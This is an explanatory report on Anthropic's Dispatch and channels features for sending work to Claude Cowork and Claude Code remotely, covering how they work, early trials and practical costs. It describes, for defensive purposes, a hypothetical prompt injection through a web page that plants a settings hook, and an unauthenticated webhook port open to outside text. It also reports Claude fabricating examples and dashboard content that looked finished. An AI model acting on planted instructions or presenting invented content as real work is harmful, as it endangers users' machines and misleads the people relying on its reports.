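# Dispatch and channels: sending tasks to Claude Cowork and Claude Code from a phone or chat app

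## What Anthropic released in March 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic released Dispatch and channels, two features for giving work to its AI model, Claude, from a distance. Dispatch is part of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and sends tasks from the Claude phone app to the agent on the user's desktop computer. Channels send messages from outside services, at first the chat apps Telegram and Discord, into a running session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Both came out as research previews, which are early releases that may still change, and Dispatch has since changed a good deal. The July entries in Anthropic's *Release notes* record the start of Cowork sessions on remote servers, and according to *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, new users can no longer get Dispatch.

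### Agents, sessions and permission prompts

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as files, commands, browsers and connected services, whereas a plain chatbot only answers with text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If a programmer types "fix the failing tests", Claude might run the tests, read the errors, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and then run the tests again.

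Each of these steps involves a tool call. The model asks to use a tool, the software around it carries out the request, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that it has finished or that it needs more context. That judgement can be wrong, so a finished task still needs checking.

A session is one running conversation with an agent, together with its context, tools and permissions. A new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, though saved notes and standing instructions can carry over. Within a session, the user can interrupt the agent at any point, and the agent can interrupt the user with a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, Claude asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command.

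Agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting Claude to other tools and data. A connector is a ready-made MCP link to a service such as Slack or a calendar. If no connector exists, Claude may fall back on computer use, operating the screen, mouse and keyboard directly.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's commands run, so that a bad command cannot freely reach the rest of the machine. The agent can still do harm in other ways, such as sending a foolish email from an account the user has connected.

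### Two agents that kept people at their desks

Claude Code began as a program for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. It can do anything a person could do from that window, which turned out to include much more than programming, but having to use the terminal was a drawback for non-programmers. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, software developer Simon Willison (2026) called it a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool.

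Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes it as a more approachable product built on the same foundations as Claude Code. The user picks a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files there, for example to sort a downloads folder or turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that at launch it was available only to subscribers to Max, a plan that cost $100 or $200 a month. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got it four days later. The first version needed a Mac, and Windows support followed on 10 February.

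Both products worked on the user's own machine, which was much of their appeal because the files and programs were already there. But the user also had to control them from that machine. A Claude Code session ran in a terminal window, where permission prompts appeared and waited for an answer. Cowork ran in an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) under the Claude desktop app, and it wasn't available in the iPhone app. *What are Claude Code channels?*, a post by Cyrus, a company that sells a related product, describes the usual annoyance of developers who start a task, leave for lunch, and come back to find that Claude stopped at a permission prompt soon after they left.

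Programmers had one way around this, Claude Code on the web, which The Decoder noted had run tasks in Anthropic's cloud since 2025. But a cloud session does not have the user's local files, programs and settings, so it could not replace a session on the user's own computer.

### OpenClaw and the case for texting an agent

Some people were already using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 under the name Warelay. It runs on the user's computer and carries out tasks the user sends through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, such as checking email, booking a table or finding a file.

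Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called it the fastest-growing open-source project in history and tried to explain why in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, a few weeks after Dispatch appeared. *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* argues that most people get much less out of AI models than the models can already do, in large part because they use them through a chatbot window. Mollick cites a study in which a small group of financial professionals did a complex valuation task with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers estimated the workers' mental load from each turn of the transcripts. AI made the workers more productive, but long blocks of text and offers to pursue new topics seemed to cancel some of the gain, and the least experienced workers suffered most.

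On this account, programmers had moved beyond the chatbot because AI companies employ programmers and build tools for them. OpenClaw let other people do the same. They could instruct an agent as they would a person, in an app they already used every day, and the agent worked on their actual files.

The study supports only the first half of this, because it looked at chatbots. Mollick's claim about why OpenClaw spread is based on his own reading of the product. A Telegram thread is also a chat window, so if Mollick is right, the familiar app matters because the agent behind it returns finished work, and a chatbot on WhatsApp would not have been as successful.

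Mollick also called OpenClaw "a security nightmare". The essay does not list the risks, but it describes Cowork as sandboxed and therefore safer and more limited than OpenClaw. The worry is presumably that an agent like OpenClaw can misuse the access to email, files and programs that makes it useful. When Anthropic launched Cowork, it warned of two ways this could happen. Claude might misread an instruction and delete files, and attackers might plant text on the internet to alter its plans.

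Mollick saw Cowork with Dispatch as Anthropic's answer to OpenClaw. He is probably right about the timing and the form, but the idea of reaching Cowork from other devices was older. Anthropic listed "cross-device sync" among its plans for Cowork on 12 January, more than two weeks before Steinberger's project took the name OpenClaw.

### Four weeks of launches

The dates below come from Anthropic's release notes for the Claude apps and its changelog for Claude Code. VentureBeat reported which subscription plans included Remote Control, and TechFeed's *Assign tasks to Claude from anywhere in Cowork* records the launch-day system requirements for Dispatch. Anthropic sells the Pro and Max plans to individuals and the Team and Enterprise plans to organizations.

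| Date in 2026 | Release | Plans at launch | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Remote Control | Max, with Pro to follow; not Team or Enterprise | Claude Code on the user's machine, plus a browser or the Claude phone app |
| 17 March | Dispatch | Max, then Pro within two days | Claude desktop app on macOS or Windows x64, plus the Claude phone app |
| 19–20 March | Channels | Individual users opt in; Team and Enterprise need an administrator's consent | Claude Code 2.1.80 or later, plus Telegram or Discord |
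| 23 March | Computer use; Dispatch for Claude Code | Pro and Max | Claude desktop app on macOS, and on Windows by June at the latest |

Remote Control let users read and type into a Claude Code session from a phone or a browser while the session ran on their computer. Someone still had to start the session at the computer with a typed command. The first version was rough. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code Remote Control*, got an error message about account permissions, fixed it by logging out and in again, and found that one machine could run only one such session at a time. If the computer lost its network connection for about ten minutes, the session ended.

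Dispatch did something similar for Cowork, without the terminal. The user scanned a QR code to pair the phone with the desktop app, then continued a single conversation with Claude across both devices. The computer had to stay awake with the app open. MacStories' *Hands-On with Claude Dispatch for Cowork* describes a launch-day trial of about a dozen small errands on a Mac Studio, and puts the chance of any one working at about 50/50. Dispatch was good at finding and summarizing things, such as a particular screenshot or the latest note in a Notion database. It could not share what it had found, and a request for unfinished tasks in the to-do app Todoist ended in an authorization error. It was also so slow that the reviewer sent several requests before noticing that Claude was working on all of them. This was one person's afternoon of use, but there is other evidence of early problems. On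 29 March Anthropic fixed a bug that had kept Dispatch messages from arriving.

Channels came two or three days after Dispatch. The changelog lists them under 19 March, and NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.80* ties them to that version of Claude Code, but Thariq, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, announced them publicly on 20 March in a post that Cyrus reproduces. The preview started with Telegram, Discord and a practice channel that runs entirely on the user's computer. Anthropic added iMessage later. This was the closest Anthropic had come to OpenClaw's way of working, and Mollick remarked the same day on how quickly the Claude team had learned from OpenClaw. Also on 20 March, Anthropic added permission relay, which forwards permission prompts through a channel to the user's phone. Without it, a user could start a task from a phone, but the session would stop at the first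 permission prompt until someone returned to the computer.

The last launch, on 23 March, added computer use to Cowork and Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026). It also extended Dispatch to coding, so a message from a phone could start a Claude Code session as well as a Cowork one. Claude tries connectors first and controls the browser, mouse and keyboard only when no connector exists. Anthropic said that working through the screen is slower and that complex tasks sometimes need a second try. It advised people to start with apps they trust and avoid using it with sensitive data. The launch covered the desktop app, and the terminal version of Claude Code got computer use a week later, according to Anthropic's *What's new*.

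Mollick's trial of the combination went better than the one on launch day. From his phone, he asked Claude to check whether a graph in a recent presentation was up to date and to replace it if not. Claude opened the PowerPoint file and searched the computer for newer data. A website blocked one download, but when Mollick supplied a link to a more recent paper, Claude fetched it, cut out the new graph and put it on the slide. He judged the results very impressive but called computer use "error-prone in practice". A reader who commented under the essay was less impressed by the morning briefings Mollick had also tried. The reader wrote that even a slightly wrong briefing could ruin an important meeting, so one has to check everything anyway.

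### Dispatch and channels side by side

With Dispatch, the owner of a Claude account writes a message in the Claude app. According to Anthropic's guide to the feature, the message goes to a coordinating agent on the owner's desktop computer, which starts separate Cowork or Claude Code sessions for the work. A channel carries messages from Telegram, Discord or another outside service into a Claude Code session that the user has already opened. The sender can be anyone whose account the user has put on an allowlist, or an automated service such as a system that reports failed software builds. Events arrive only while the session is open, according to Anthropic's channels documentation.

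## How Dispatch turns a phone message into finished work

Suppose a product manager on a train uses Dispatch to ask Claude to write this week's status report from the sales figures in a spreadsheet on the office computer. Claude should also add what the support team has said in Slack about a bug in the export tool, fix the bug, and link to the pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues review before accepting it). This request involves most of the design because it needs a local file, a connected service and a code change.

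### From the phone to the desktop

The computer has to be ready before the manager leaves. According to Anthropic's documentation, the computer registers as a Dispatch host, a machine that can take tasks from its owner's phone, while the Claude desktop app is running. The first time, the owner also completes a short setup, with one switch to give Claude access to files and another to keep the computer awake. The phone needs no further configuration because Dispatch uses the connectors, plugins and file access the owner already has in Cowork.

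Pluto Security traced the route of a phone message by taking apart the desktop app and reading its logs. The phone sends the message to Anthropic's servers, and the desktop app picks it up through a connection it keeps open to them. The app then hands the message to the Dispatch agent, a session that stays alive between tasks. The agent starts a child task, checks that task's transcript from time to time, and returns the result to the phone by the same route.

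Pluto also noticed that the logs do not record which device a message came from. An instruction typed by a colleague at the manager's desk would look the same in the logs as a message sent from the train. Pluto studied the app from outside, and Anthropic may have changed the logging since.

Every message goes into one thread, which is the same on the phone and the desktop and never resets. The manager can therefore write "same format as last week" without explaining the format again, or start a task on the train and ask for corrections at the desk.

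### How the Dispatch agent splits the work

The Dispatch agent decides how to divide the request and starts one or more child tasks, each in a separate session with its own context. It also chooses the kind of session, following a rule that Anthropic's *Run tasks in the background with Dispatch* gave as of July 2026. The agent sends coding work, such as fixing a bug or running tests, to Claude Code, in a workspace the user has already set up. It sends research, writing and organizing files to Cowork, in the project the user names or a default one.

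The user can override the choice of session by asking for a Claude Code session, and can name the workspace or project to use. If the user doesn't name one, the agent lists what is available and picks. Naming the right one is useful for a manager with several similar code folders, because the agent could otherwise guess wrong and change the wrong program.

Child tasks cannot start children of their own, so the structure is never more than two levels deep. If the coding task turns out to be three jobs, it must either do all three itself or report back so the Dispatch agent can start new tasks. Pluto found that child tasks also cannot read each other's transcripts, and argues that this limits the damage any one of them can do.

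The drawback of this isolation is that one child's findings have to pass through the Dispatch agent, or through a file in a shared folder, before another child can use them. Suppose the Slack search finds that support *thinks* the bug affects only invoices in euros, but nobody has checked. If the Dispatch agent shortens this to "the bug affects euro invoices" when it briefs the child that writes the report, that child will present a guess as fact and have no way to detect the error. Product Compass' *The Claude Dispatch Guide*, a product manager's account of 48 hours with the feature, describes a milder version of this problem. The Dispatch agent tended to write imprecise instructions for its child tasks until the product manager had it read a file of standing instructions first.

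For the status report, the agent might divide the work as follows.

| Child task | Session | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Total the week's sales from the spreadsheet | Cowork | Claude has no access to the folder, or finds two versions of the file |
| Collect the support team's messages about the bug | Cowork | The Slack connector's authorization has expired, or the connector asks for approval on every call |
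| Find the bug, change the code, run the tests, open a pull request | Claude Code | A command needs approval, the tests fail, or Claude lacks the team's instructions for the project |
| Write the report from the other three results | Cowork | An earlier result is missing, or Claude cannot save the file where the manager wants it |

The first three tasks can run at the same time, and the fourth has to wait for them. The agent could also give the spreadsheet, the Slack search and the report to a single Cowork session, which would be slower but would avoid most of the copying between sessions.

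Some of these failures are easy to spot, such as a missing spreadsheet, which Claude will probably ask about. A missing approval is harder to notice. If nobody answers a child task's permission prompt within ten minutes, the task continues without the action. The manager might then get a finished report whose paragraph on the bug is thin because Claude wrote it without the Slack messages.

If a connector is missing, Claude may still be able to continue the task by operating the screen. To read Slack this way, it needs the manager's permission to use the Slack app. In a Code session that Dispatch started, app permissions expire after 30 minutes, according to Anthropic's reference for the desktop app, so Claude may have to ask again during a long job.

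### Why a Code task can ignore the folder's own settings

In Claude Code, a project folder can have its own settings. A file called CLAUDE.md holds standing instructions in plain language, such as which tests to run before opening a pull request. Permission rules list what Claude may do without asking and what it may not do at all. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. MCP servers and plugins add tools.

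When Dispatch starts a Code task in a folder that Cowork can also reach, Claude Code uses none of these. Anthropic says this is because a Cowork task could have changed them.

In a local Cowork session, shell commands and any code Claude writes run inside a virtual machine, but Claude reads and writes files in connected folders directly on the computer. Suppose that on Monday a Cowork task reads a web page containing a planted instruction that leads Claude to add a hook to the settings in the manager's code folder. The hook is only text, so nothing happens yet. On Tuesday the manager asks Dispatch to fix a bug in that folder. If the new Code session loaded the folder's settings, it would run the hook as a command on the real computer, outside the virtual machine.

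No attacker is necessary. A Cowork task with orders to tidy the folder might rewrite CLAUDE.md or drop a permission rule that looked redundant.

Sessions that the user starts from the Code tab of the desktop app still load the folder's settings. The documentation does not explain the difference, but presumably the reason is that a person chose to open the session in that folder. This choice is a fairly weak safeguard, because few people reread their hooks before starting work, and the altered file is still there when they open the Code tab later. The rule does prevent the fully automatic chain, in which one agent edits the settings and another loads them without anyone at the computer.

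The rule also excludes useful instructions and safeguards. In the example, the team's CLAUDE.md might list which tests to run. The child task would not load that file, so it could run the wrong tests before opening the pull request. If the folder's settings forbid Claude to open a file of passwords, that ban probably won't apply either, unless the user has also set it somewhere outside the folder.

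The manager can get around this by, for example, putting the essential instructions in the message, keeping the code in a folder that Cowork cannot reach, or starting the session from the Code tab. Product Compass' trick of having the Dispatch agent read CLAUDE.md before it delegates might also help, since the agent could then repeat the instructions in its brief. But it would also repeat anything a Cowork task had slipped into that file. The trick dates from the first weeks of Dispatch. The July version of the documentation does not mention the settings rule, so Anthropic seems to have added the rule, or at least documented it, in the second half of 2026.

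### What the user sees

By default, Claude posts the finished spreadsheet, memo or pull request in the thread without listing the steps it took, according to Anthropic's help article. The manager gets a phone notification when a task finishes or needs their approval.

Each child task appears in the desktop sidebar, where the manager can open the full transcript to see every action Claude took and every file it made. The manager can also send a follow-up message directly to that task, or ask the Dispatch agent for a new task that builds on the result. For the bug fix, the Code tab also shows the changes file by file, and the manager can comment on a particular line for Claude to act on.

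The July documentation lists six states for a child task: running, awaiting input, awaiting an answer to a question, completed, stopped by an error, and archived by the user. "Completed" means only that the task finished, so a task that added up the wrong column of the spreadsheet would still count as completed.

In an ordinary Cowork chat, the manager might have noticed the wrong column as Claude worked. With Dispatch, the manager gets a total and has to open the spreadsheet task's transcript to find out where it came from. It can even be unclear from the phone whether Claude is working. Several times, Pluto saw no sign of progress on the phone while the agent was busy on the desktop.

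### Memory and recurring tasks

Anthropic's help article says that Claude remembers earlier work and the user's preferences between sessions, and that the user can view, edit and delete these memories. But Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that sessions running locally on the user's computer do not use memory, and Dispatch runs its tasks locally.

Both can be true if the continuity comes from the thread itself. The Dispatch agent still has access to last week's conversation and can pass the relevant part to a new child task. If so, the child task that writes the report receives last week's format only if the Dispatch agent passes it on. A model can also process only so much conversation at once. Claude Code automatically summarizes a session when it fills up, and a thread that never resets presumably needs something similar, so small details from months ago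 may be lost.

If the manager wants the report every Friday, Dispatch can set up a scheduled task. These tasks originally ran on the user's computer, which caused problems when the computer went to sleep. Anthropic's June release notes for the desktop app (2026) list a fix for scheduled tasks that started many duplicate runs at once when the computer woke up. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, each scheduled task is now its own Cowork session and runs on remote servers, even when the computer is asleep.

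That works well for the Slack part of the report. The spreadsheet is harder to include because it is on the office computer. If the manager picks a local folder for the task, the task runs only while the computer is awake and the desktop app is open. Moving the spreadsheet to a connected service such as Google Drive would avoid this. If a connector's settings require Claude to ask for approval every time, a scheduled task may also wait for an answer or finish without the connector.

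### The early trials

Several people published accounts of using Dispatch within about six weeks of its launch. Each describes one person's experience with an early version, and none compares Dispatch with other ways of doing the same work.

MacStories tried thirteen tasks for its launch-day review, which put the odds of success at about even. Some tasks only involved finding something, such as the latest email or a screenshot containing certain words. Others asked Claude to do something on the Mac, such as opening the Shortcuts app, sending a screenshot to a colleague by iMessage, or fetching the address of the current Safari tab with a short script that Claude itself suggested. When the reviewer asked for screenshots of the Shortcuts app, Claude found images with "shortcuts" in the filename, a reasonable guess but not what the reviewer wanted.

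The verdict applies to that mix of tasks, and someone who only wanted summaries would have had better odds. Thirteen tasks, each apparently tried once, are also too few for a precise estimate. Even an exact count of six or seven successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

The slide update Mollick described in One Useful Thing was a single task but a harder one, and it went roughly as a Dispatch task should. Claude did most of the job alone, and when a blocked download held it up, Mollick supplied the missing piece in the same thread. The result was easy to check because Mollick knew the presentation and had to look at only one graph. He described work of this kind as usually close enough to save a lot of time, which is more cautious than it may sound. A status report with twenty figures from three sources would take much longer to check.

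*I used Claude's new Dispatch feature for a month* (Gioino, 2026) describes the longest trial, in which an editor at Fortune used Dispatch to find lost files, pick out the important emails before a meeting and compile receipts for expense reports. The company's IT department insisted on a separate test laptop. Claude had trouble opening the Shortcuts app and sending a screenshot outside the Claude app, and sometimes it was quicker to open the downloads folder and pick out the file by hand. Gioino's rule of thumb was to let Claude search, summarize and draft freely, but to require approval before it sends, deletes, buys or changes anything important.

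There are reasons to discount this account, even though it draws on a month of use rather than an afternoon. Several of its tests closely match those in the MacStories review, including the latest note in a Notion database, the notes saved that day, a web address added to the same database, and the screenshot from earlier in the session. Both of the main failures match too. Fortune states that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the story and that an editor checked the facts. The article also says that Dispatch had not yet reached the cheaper Pro plan, but Pro subscribers had received it more than five weeks earlier. Gioino may simply have repeated the published tests, but the matching results are not independent confirmation. The most useful part is probably the remarks about the laptop and the IT department, which do not appear in the MacStories review.

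The Product Compass trial was shorter but much more intensive, with more than 60 task sessions in 48 hours. The author ran several at once while walking the dog or standing beside a children's jump arena, and estimates that about 25 minutes spent directing Claude on one such day produced more than three hours of work. The tasks included a summary of competitors' news, a page for sponsors, and an infographic revised in four rounds from the phone.

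Two of the faults the author found were gaps in the product. Files could not pass between the phone and Dispatch in either direction, so the author synced the working folder with Google Drive and opened the results there. Someone had also noticed that Dispatch could start Claude Code sessions, but these did not really work yet. Anthropic has since at least partly closed both gaps. It officially launched Dispatch for Claude Code, and according to its help article, users can open finished files directly on the phone.

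The most detailed figures come from The Atomic Builder's *I Went Shopping While My AI Did a Week's Worth of Work*, a newsletter post about one day of use. The author sent eight prepared tasks from a London shopping centre, starting around half past nine. They included research on what business leaders were writing about AI agents on LinkedIn, a clean-up of the downloads folder, a small web app and a newsletter draft. By evening the tasks had produced 21 separate outputs. The author rates 12 of them (57%) as ready to use or needing light editing, 6 (29%) as usable with reservations, and 3 (14%) as needing verification.

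These numbers are less solid than they look, because the breakdown seems to rest largely on Claude's own grading of its work, which was the last task of the day. Claude usefully marked some engagement figures as estimates and warned the author to check certain outputs before sharing them. But the newsletter draft used made-up examples instead of the day's real data and had to be completely rewritten. The LinkedIn dashboard was also partly fabricated, though it read fluently and looked finished. The author admits that these inventions would have been published without a careful review.

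Three files that Claude created also got stuck in their tasks' sandboxes and never reached the author's own folders. For the status report, the failure to expect at the last step is that the thread shows the report as finished but the manager cannot find it.

The author still judged the day a success, because reviewing and editing took an evening, while producing the same material by hand would have taken days. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I tried Claude’s new Cowork feature*, which gives no task list or scores, saved some time but doubted that it was worth letting Claude do a task only to go back and review the work. The two disagree less than it seems, because they are judging different jobs. A web app takes far longer to build than to look at, but checking a summary of a few emails properly means reading the emails, which leaves little time saved.

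The Atomic Builder also found that taking about a minute to write a specific request produced better work than sending a quick, vague one, and that naming the format of the result in advance helped. This fits the way Dispatch passes work along. If the user leaves out a detail, the Dispatch agent has to find it in the thread or guess it, and the child task then works from that guess.

All of this evidence is at least seven months old, and both the model and the app have changed since. New trials are also harder to find because Anthropic no longer offers Dispatch to new users. The old success rates are weak evidence of how Dispatch performs in December 2026. The doubts about checking are more likely to still apply, because they depend on how the user receives the work.

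### The practical costs

One setting keeps a desktop computer awake for Dispatch. Using a laptop is more trouble because closing the lid can put it to sleep and stop the work, and because users have to leave behind a computer that many would otherwise take with them.

Gioino also had to leave the laptop unlocked and found this unnerving. Anthropic lists an awake computer and an open app as requirements, but not an unlocked screen. Claude presumably needs one only when it operates apps by mouse and keyboard, so a user who sticks to files and connectors may be able to lock the machine. This matters in an office or a shared flat, where anyone nearby could use an unlocked computer and its logged-in email account. Anthropic also warns of a separate risk, that a mistake in a chain from phone to desktop can have consequences that are hard to undo.

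The single thread is convenient for one continuing project but less so for several. The manager cannot open a second thread for a different client or start a new one when the conversation gets muddled. Child tasks have separate contexts, which helps, but the agent that briefs them has every client's work in a single context, so a format or an assumption from one client's report could end up in another's.

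Dispatch also uses up the subscriber's allowance quickly, because several sessions can run at once. The Atomic Builder describes hitting the usage limit on the most expensive plan at 12:36, after a morning of four tasks, and having to wait until two o'clock to continue.

Permission requests also interrupt the user. In the Product Compass trial, the author had to approve folder access separately for every child task. Pluto counted five such requests in a single session. The Atomic Builder's author kept getting prompts by phone while discussing trainers with a shop assistant. Splitting a job into more child tasks leads to more requests, because each new session starts without the access that the last one had.

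## How channels bring outside messages into Claude Code

A channel delivers messages to a Claude Code session that is already open, whereas Dispatch starts a new session for each piece of work. In the open session, Claude still has the conversation, the files it has read and the permissions the user has granted. Suppose a developer is working with Claude on a bug in a payment page and goes out for lunch. If the newest version of the program then fails its tests, a channel can pass the build system's report to the same session. The developer can also message the session from Telegram to ask about progress on the bug.

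Without a channel, Claude would have to check for updates itself. According to Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels*, Claude queries an ordinary MCP server during a task, and the server pushes nothing into the session. The developer could tell Claude to check the build every five minutes, but most checks would find nothing new, and each would use some of the subscription's allowance.

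### The path of a message

A channel is an MCP server, a small program that runs on the same computer as Claude Code. When the developer opens a session, Claude Code starts the channel as a subprocess. The two exchange messages over standard input and output, the plain text streams that programs on one machine often use to pass data.

How an outside message reaches the channel depends on the service. The Telegram and Discord plugins poll, which means they repeatedly check the chat service for new messages. Because the plugin makes the connection, the developer's computer doesn't need a public web address. A channel for automatic alerts usually listens on a port, a numbered entry point for network traffic, for messages from other systems. These automatic messages are called webhooks. The iMessage channel instead reads the Mac's message database and sends replies through AppleScript, a language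 for automating Mac apps.

When a message arrives, the channel sends Claude Code a notification. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, the notification has a "content" field for the text and an optional "meta" field for labels such as the sender's name, the chat ID or the severity of an alert. Claude Code wraps the text in a "channel" tag, with the labels as attributes and a "source" attribute for the channel's configured name. Claude can therefore tell a Telegram message from something the developer typed at the keyboard.

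A channel's label names may contain only letters, digits and underscores. Claude Code discards any label whose name contains other characters and gives no error, so a channel that sends "run-id" instead of "run_id" loses that label.

The channel can also give Claude instructions when it connects, such as which events to expect and whether to answer them. These instructions matter most for alerts, which rarely contain a request. After a "Build failed" alert, for example, Claude could fix the code, write an explanation or do nothing until the developer returns. The instructions have to be short because Anthropic capped all MCP server instructions at 2 KB on 26 March.

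MCP carries the notification, but the notification's name and format are Anthropic's additions to the standard, which makes channels harder to reuse with other agents. Microsoft's *Co-Pilot CLI channel-port architecture* (2026), an April design proposal that lists Claude as its author, concerns Entrabot, a program that watches for messages and email in the background and passes them to Claude Code. The proposal calls the notification non-standard and says Entrabot relies on it entirely to push messages, so a version of Entrabot for another company's agent would need a different mechanism.

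A new revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, cannot carry channel messages, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the revision as removing the sessions that used to begin each MCP connection, which may be the reason. Claude Code still uses the older handshake with programs on the user's own computer unless the user changes a setting, so existing channels keep working. If the user changes that setting and a channel connects on the new revision, Claude Code won't register the channel.

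### One-way and two-way channels

A one-way channel delivers events that Claude acts on in the session, but nothing goes back to the sender. A two-way channel also gives Claude a reply tool. To answer a Telegram message, Claude calls this tool with the chat ID and its answer, and the plugin posts the answer to Telegram.

When a question comes from Telegram, Claude answers by passing its reply to a tool. The terminal shows the incoming message, the call to the reply tool and a short confirmation such as "sent", but not the text of the reply, which the developer has to read in Telegram. If the developer types a question at the keyboard instead, Claude's answer is ordinary output and appears in the terminal.

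If Claude writes an ordinary answer without calling the reply tool, the answer presumably stays in the terminal and never reaches the phone. The channel's instructions should therefore tell Claude to call the tool and specify which chat ID to pass to it.

The reply may also need approval. In a test that Anthropic describes for developers, someone asks Claude over a channel to list the files in a folder. Claude Code treats this as harmless and lets Claude do it without asking, but opens a permission prompt when Claude tries to send the list back. A developer who first tries a channel while away from the desk could therefore be waiting for an answer that Claude has already finished. It helps to send one test message and approve the reply before leaving the desk, or to use a channel with permission relay.

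MacStories' *First Look*, a hands-on account from launch, describes using Telegram to have Claude Code transcribe podcast audio and fetch articles saved in the reading app Readwise. It identifies permission prompts as the first limitation users would probably run into.

### A build failure, from alert to response

Anthropic's developer documentation gives a worked example of a one-way channel that reports failed builds from continuous integration (CI), a common setup in which a server builds and tests a program every time someone changes the code.

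1. The developer writes a short program called webhook.ts. It listens on port 8788 of the developer's own computer and passes on whatever arrives there. The developer adds it to the list of MCP servers that Claude Code reads when it starts.
2. The developer starts Claude Code with a special option for channels that are still in development. Claude Code shows a warning, asks for consent to use the new server, and then starts the program itself.
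3. In a second terminal window, the developer imitates a CI server by sending an HTTP POST, the kind of web request that submits data. Its text is "build failed on main" with a link to run 1234. "Main" is the branch that holds the team's shared version of the code.
4. The program puts this text in the content field of a notification. It adds two labels, the path of the request ("/") and its method ("POST").
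5. Claude Code adds the source, "webhook", and delivers the tagged event to Claude. The terminal shows the event as a single line with the channel's name and the text.
6. Claude starts to respond by reading files, running commands or doing whatever else the message seems to need.

The program answers the request with "ok" once it has sent the notification. It doesn't wait for Claude, so a CI server's log would record a successful delivery even if Claude never saw the alert.

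The alert doesn't include which test failed or why, so Claude has to open the link or run the build again. The existing session helps because Claude remembers what it changed that morning and can look there first. But that memory could also mislead Claude into rewriting the payment page when a colleague's change caused the failure.

The program in this example accepts requests only from the same computer, so it would not work as is with most CI servers, which run elsewhere. The developer would have to forward the alerts to the computer or write a channel that polls the CI service, as the Telegram plugin polls Telegram.

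The example also passes on every request without checking who sent it. That is tolerable while only programs on the developer's own machine can reach the port. If the port were open to the internet, anyone who found it could send text to Claude. A longer version of the example accepts a request only if it contains the sender name "dev", but this check is only meant for testing, since anyone can type "dev". Anthropic notes that a real chat bridge should check the user ID supplied by the chat platform. A CI server has no such ID, so the natural substitute would be a secret shared between the server and the channel, or a cryptographic signature.

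A Telegram chat uses the same kind of notification but works differently at almost every other step.

| | Build-failure alert | Telegram chat |
|---|---|---|
| How the message arrives | Another system sends it to a port on the computer | The plugin asks Telegram for new messages |
| Who can send it | Anything that can reach the port, unless the channel checks | Accounts on the sender allowlist |
| What it asks for | Usually nothing, so Claude relies on the channel's instructions and the session so far | Whatever the sender writes |
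| Where the result appears | In the terminal and the changed files | In the chat, through the reply tool |
| If Claude misunderstands | Nobody learns of it until someone looks at the session | The sender can write back |

The last difference probably matters most in practice. If the developer asks from Telegram why the build failed and Claude blames the wrong file, the developer may notice and correct Claude within a minute. With the alert, Claude could spend the whole lunch break on the wrong file. An alert channel can avoid this with a reply tool that posts to the team's chat, or with instructions for Claude to investigate without changing the code.

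### When a message gets no answer

Events arrive only while the session is open, so closing the terminal cuts off the channel. The plugin stops too, so the Telegram bot can't reply that the session is closed. To keep a channel available at all times, Anthropic suggests running Claude in a background process or in a terminal that stays open. The computer presumably has to stay awake as well, as it does for Dispatch.

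Within an open session, events wait in a queue and Claude handles them in order. If several arrive while Claude is busy, Claude Code delivers them together on the next turn, and Claude handles them as a group. This helps when a failed build is followed two minutes later by a successful one, because Claude sees both and has nothing to fix. But a Telegram message such as "stop, wrong branch" also appears to join the queue, so Claude might read it only after finishing the work, whereas a user at the terminal can interrupt Claude immediately. Anthropic recommends running a separate session for each unrelated stream of events so that they don't delay each other.

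Claude Code never confirms that an event has reached Claude. A successful send shows only that the channel wrote the notification to its connection. If the session hasn't loaded the program as a channel, or if the organization's policy blocks it, Claude Code drops the event and returns no error. A developer who needs confirmation can have the channel keep a record of its events and give Claude a tool to report on each one. The channel could then resend any event that has no report, although Claude might repeat work if it had already handled the event and only the report was lost.

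The plugin can also crash. Claude Code tries up to five times to reconnect a remote MCP server that disconnects, but it doesn't automatically reconnect local servers, which include the standard channels. If the Telegram plugin crashes, it stays down until someone at the computer restarts it.

All of this is hard to diagnose from a phone, because almost every failure produces the same silence.

| Why no answer comes | What someone at the computer would find |
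|---|---|
| The session has ended | No Claude Code session running |
| The developer didn't turn the channel on for this session | No startup notice about the channel |
| The organization blocks channels | A warning from when the session started |
| The plugin has crashed | A failed status in the list of MCP servers |
| The sender isn't on the allowlist | Nothing, because the plugin drops the message |
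| Claude is busy | An earlier task still running |
| Claude needs permission for an action or for the reply | An open permission prompt |
| Claude didn't use the reply tool | The answer, in the terminal |

A block by the organization can be especially confusing because the plugin still connects and its tools still work. Claude could send a message to Telegram but would never receive the response.

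Claude can also hold up the session by asking a question. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions and another for getting a plan approved, and both need input at the terminal. On 25 March Anthropic disabled these tools in every session with channels. By November, Anthropic's guide mentioned this restriction only for non-interactive mode, in which Claude Code runs from a script and nobody can type answers. So the tools seem to be available again in ordinary sessions, where a question could wait on the screen until the developer comes back.

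### Who may send

To set up the Telegram channel, the developer creates a bot (an automated Telegram account) and gives the plugin the bot's token, which works like a password. Discord requires the same steps and a few extra settings, including one that lets the bot read message content. A bot has a username that other people can write to, so every approved channel plugin keeps an allowlist of senders and silently drops messages from anyone else.

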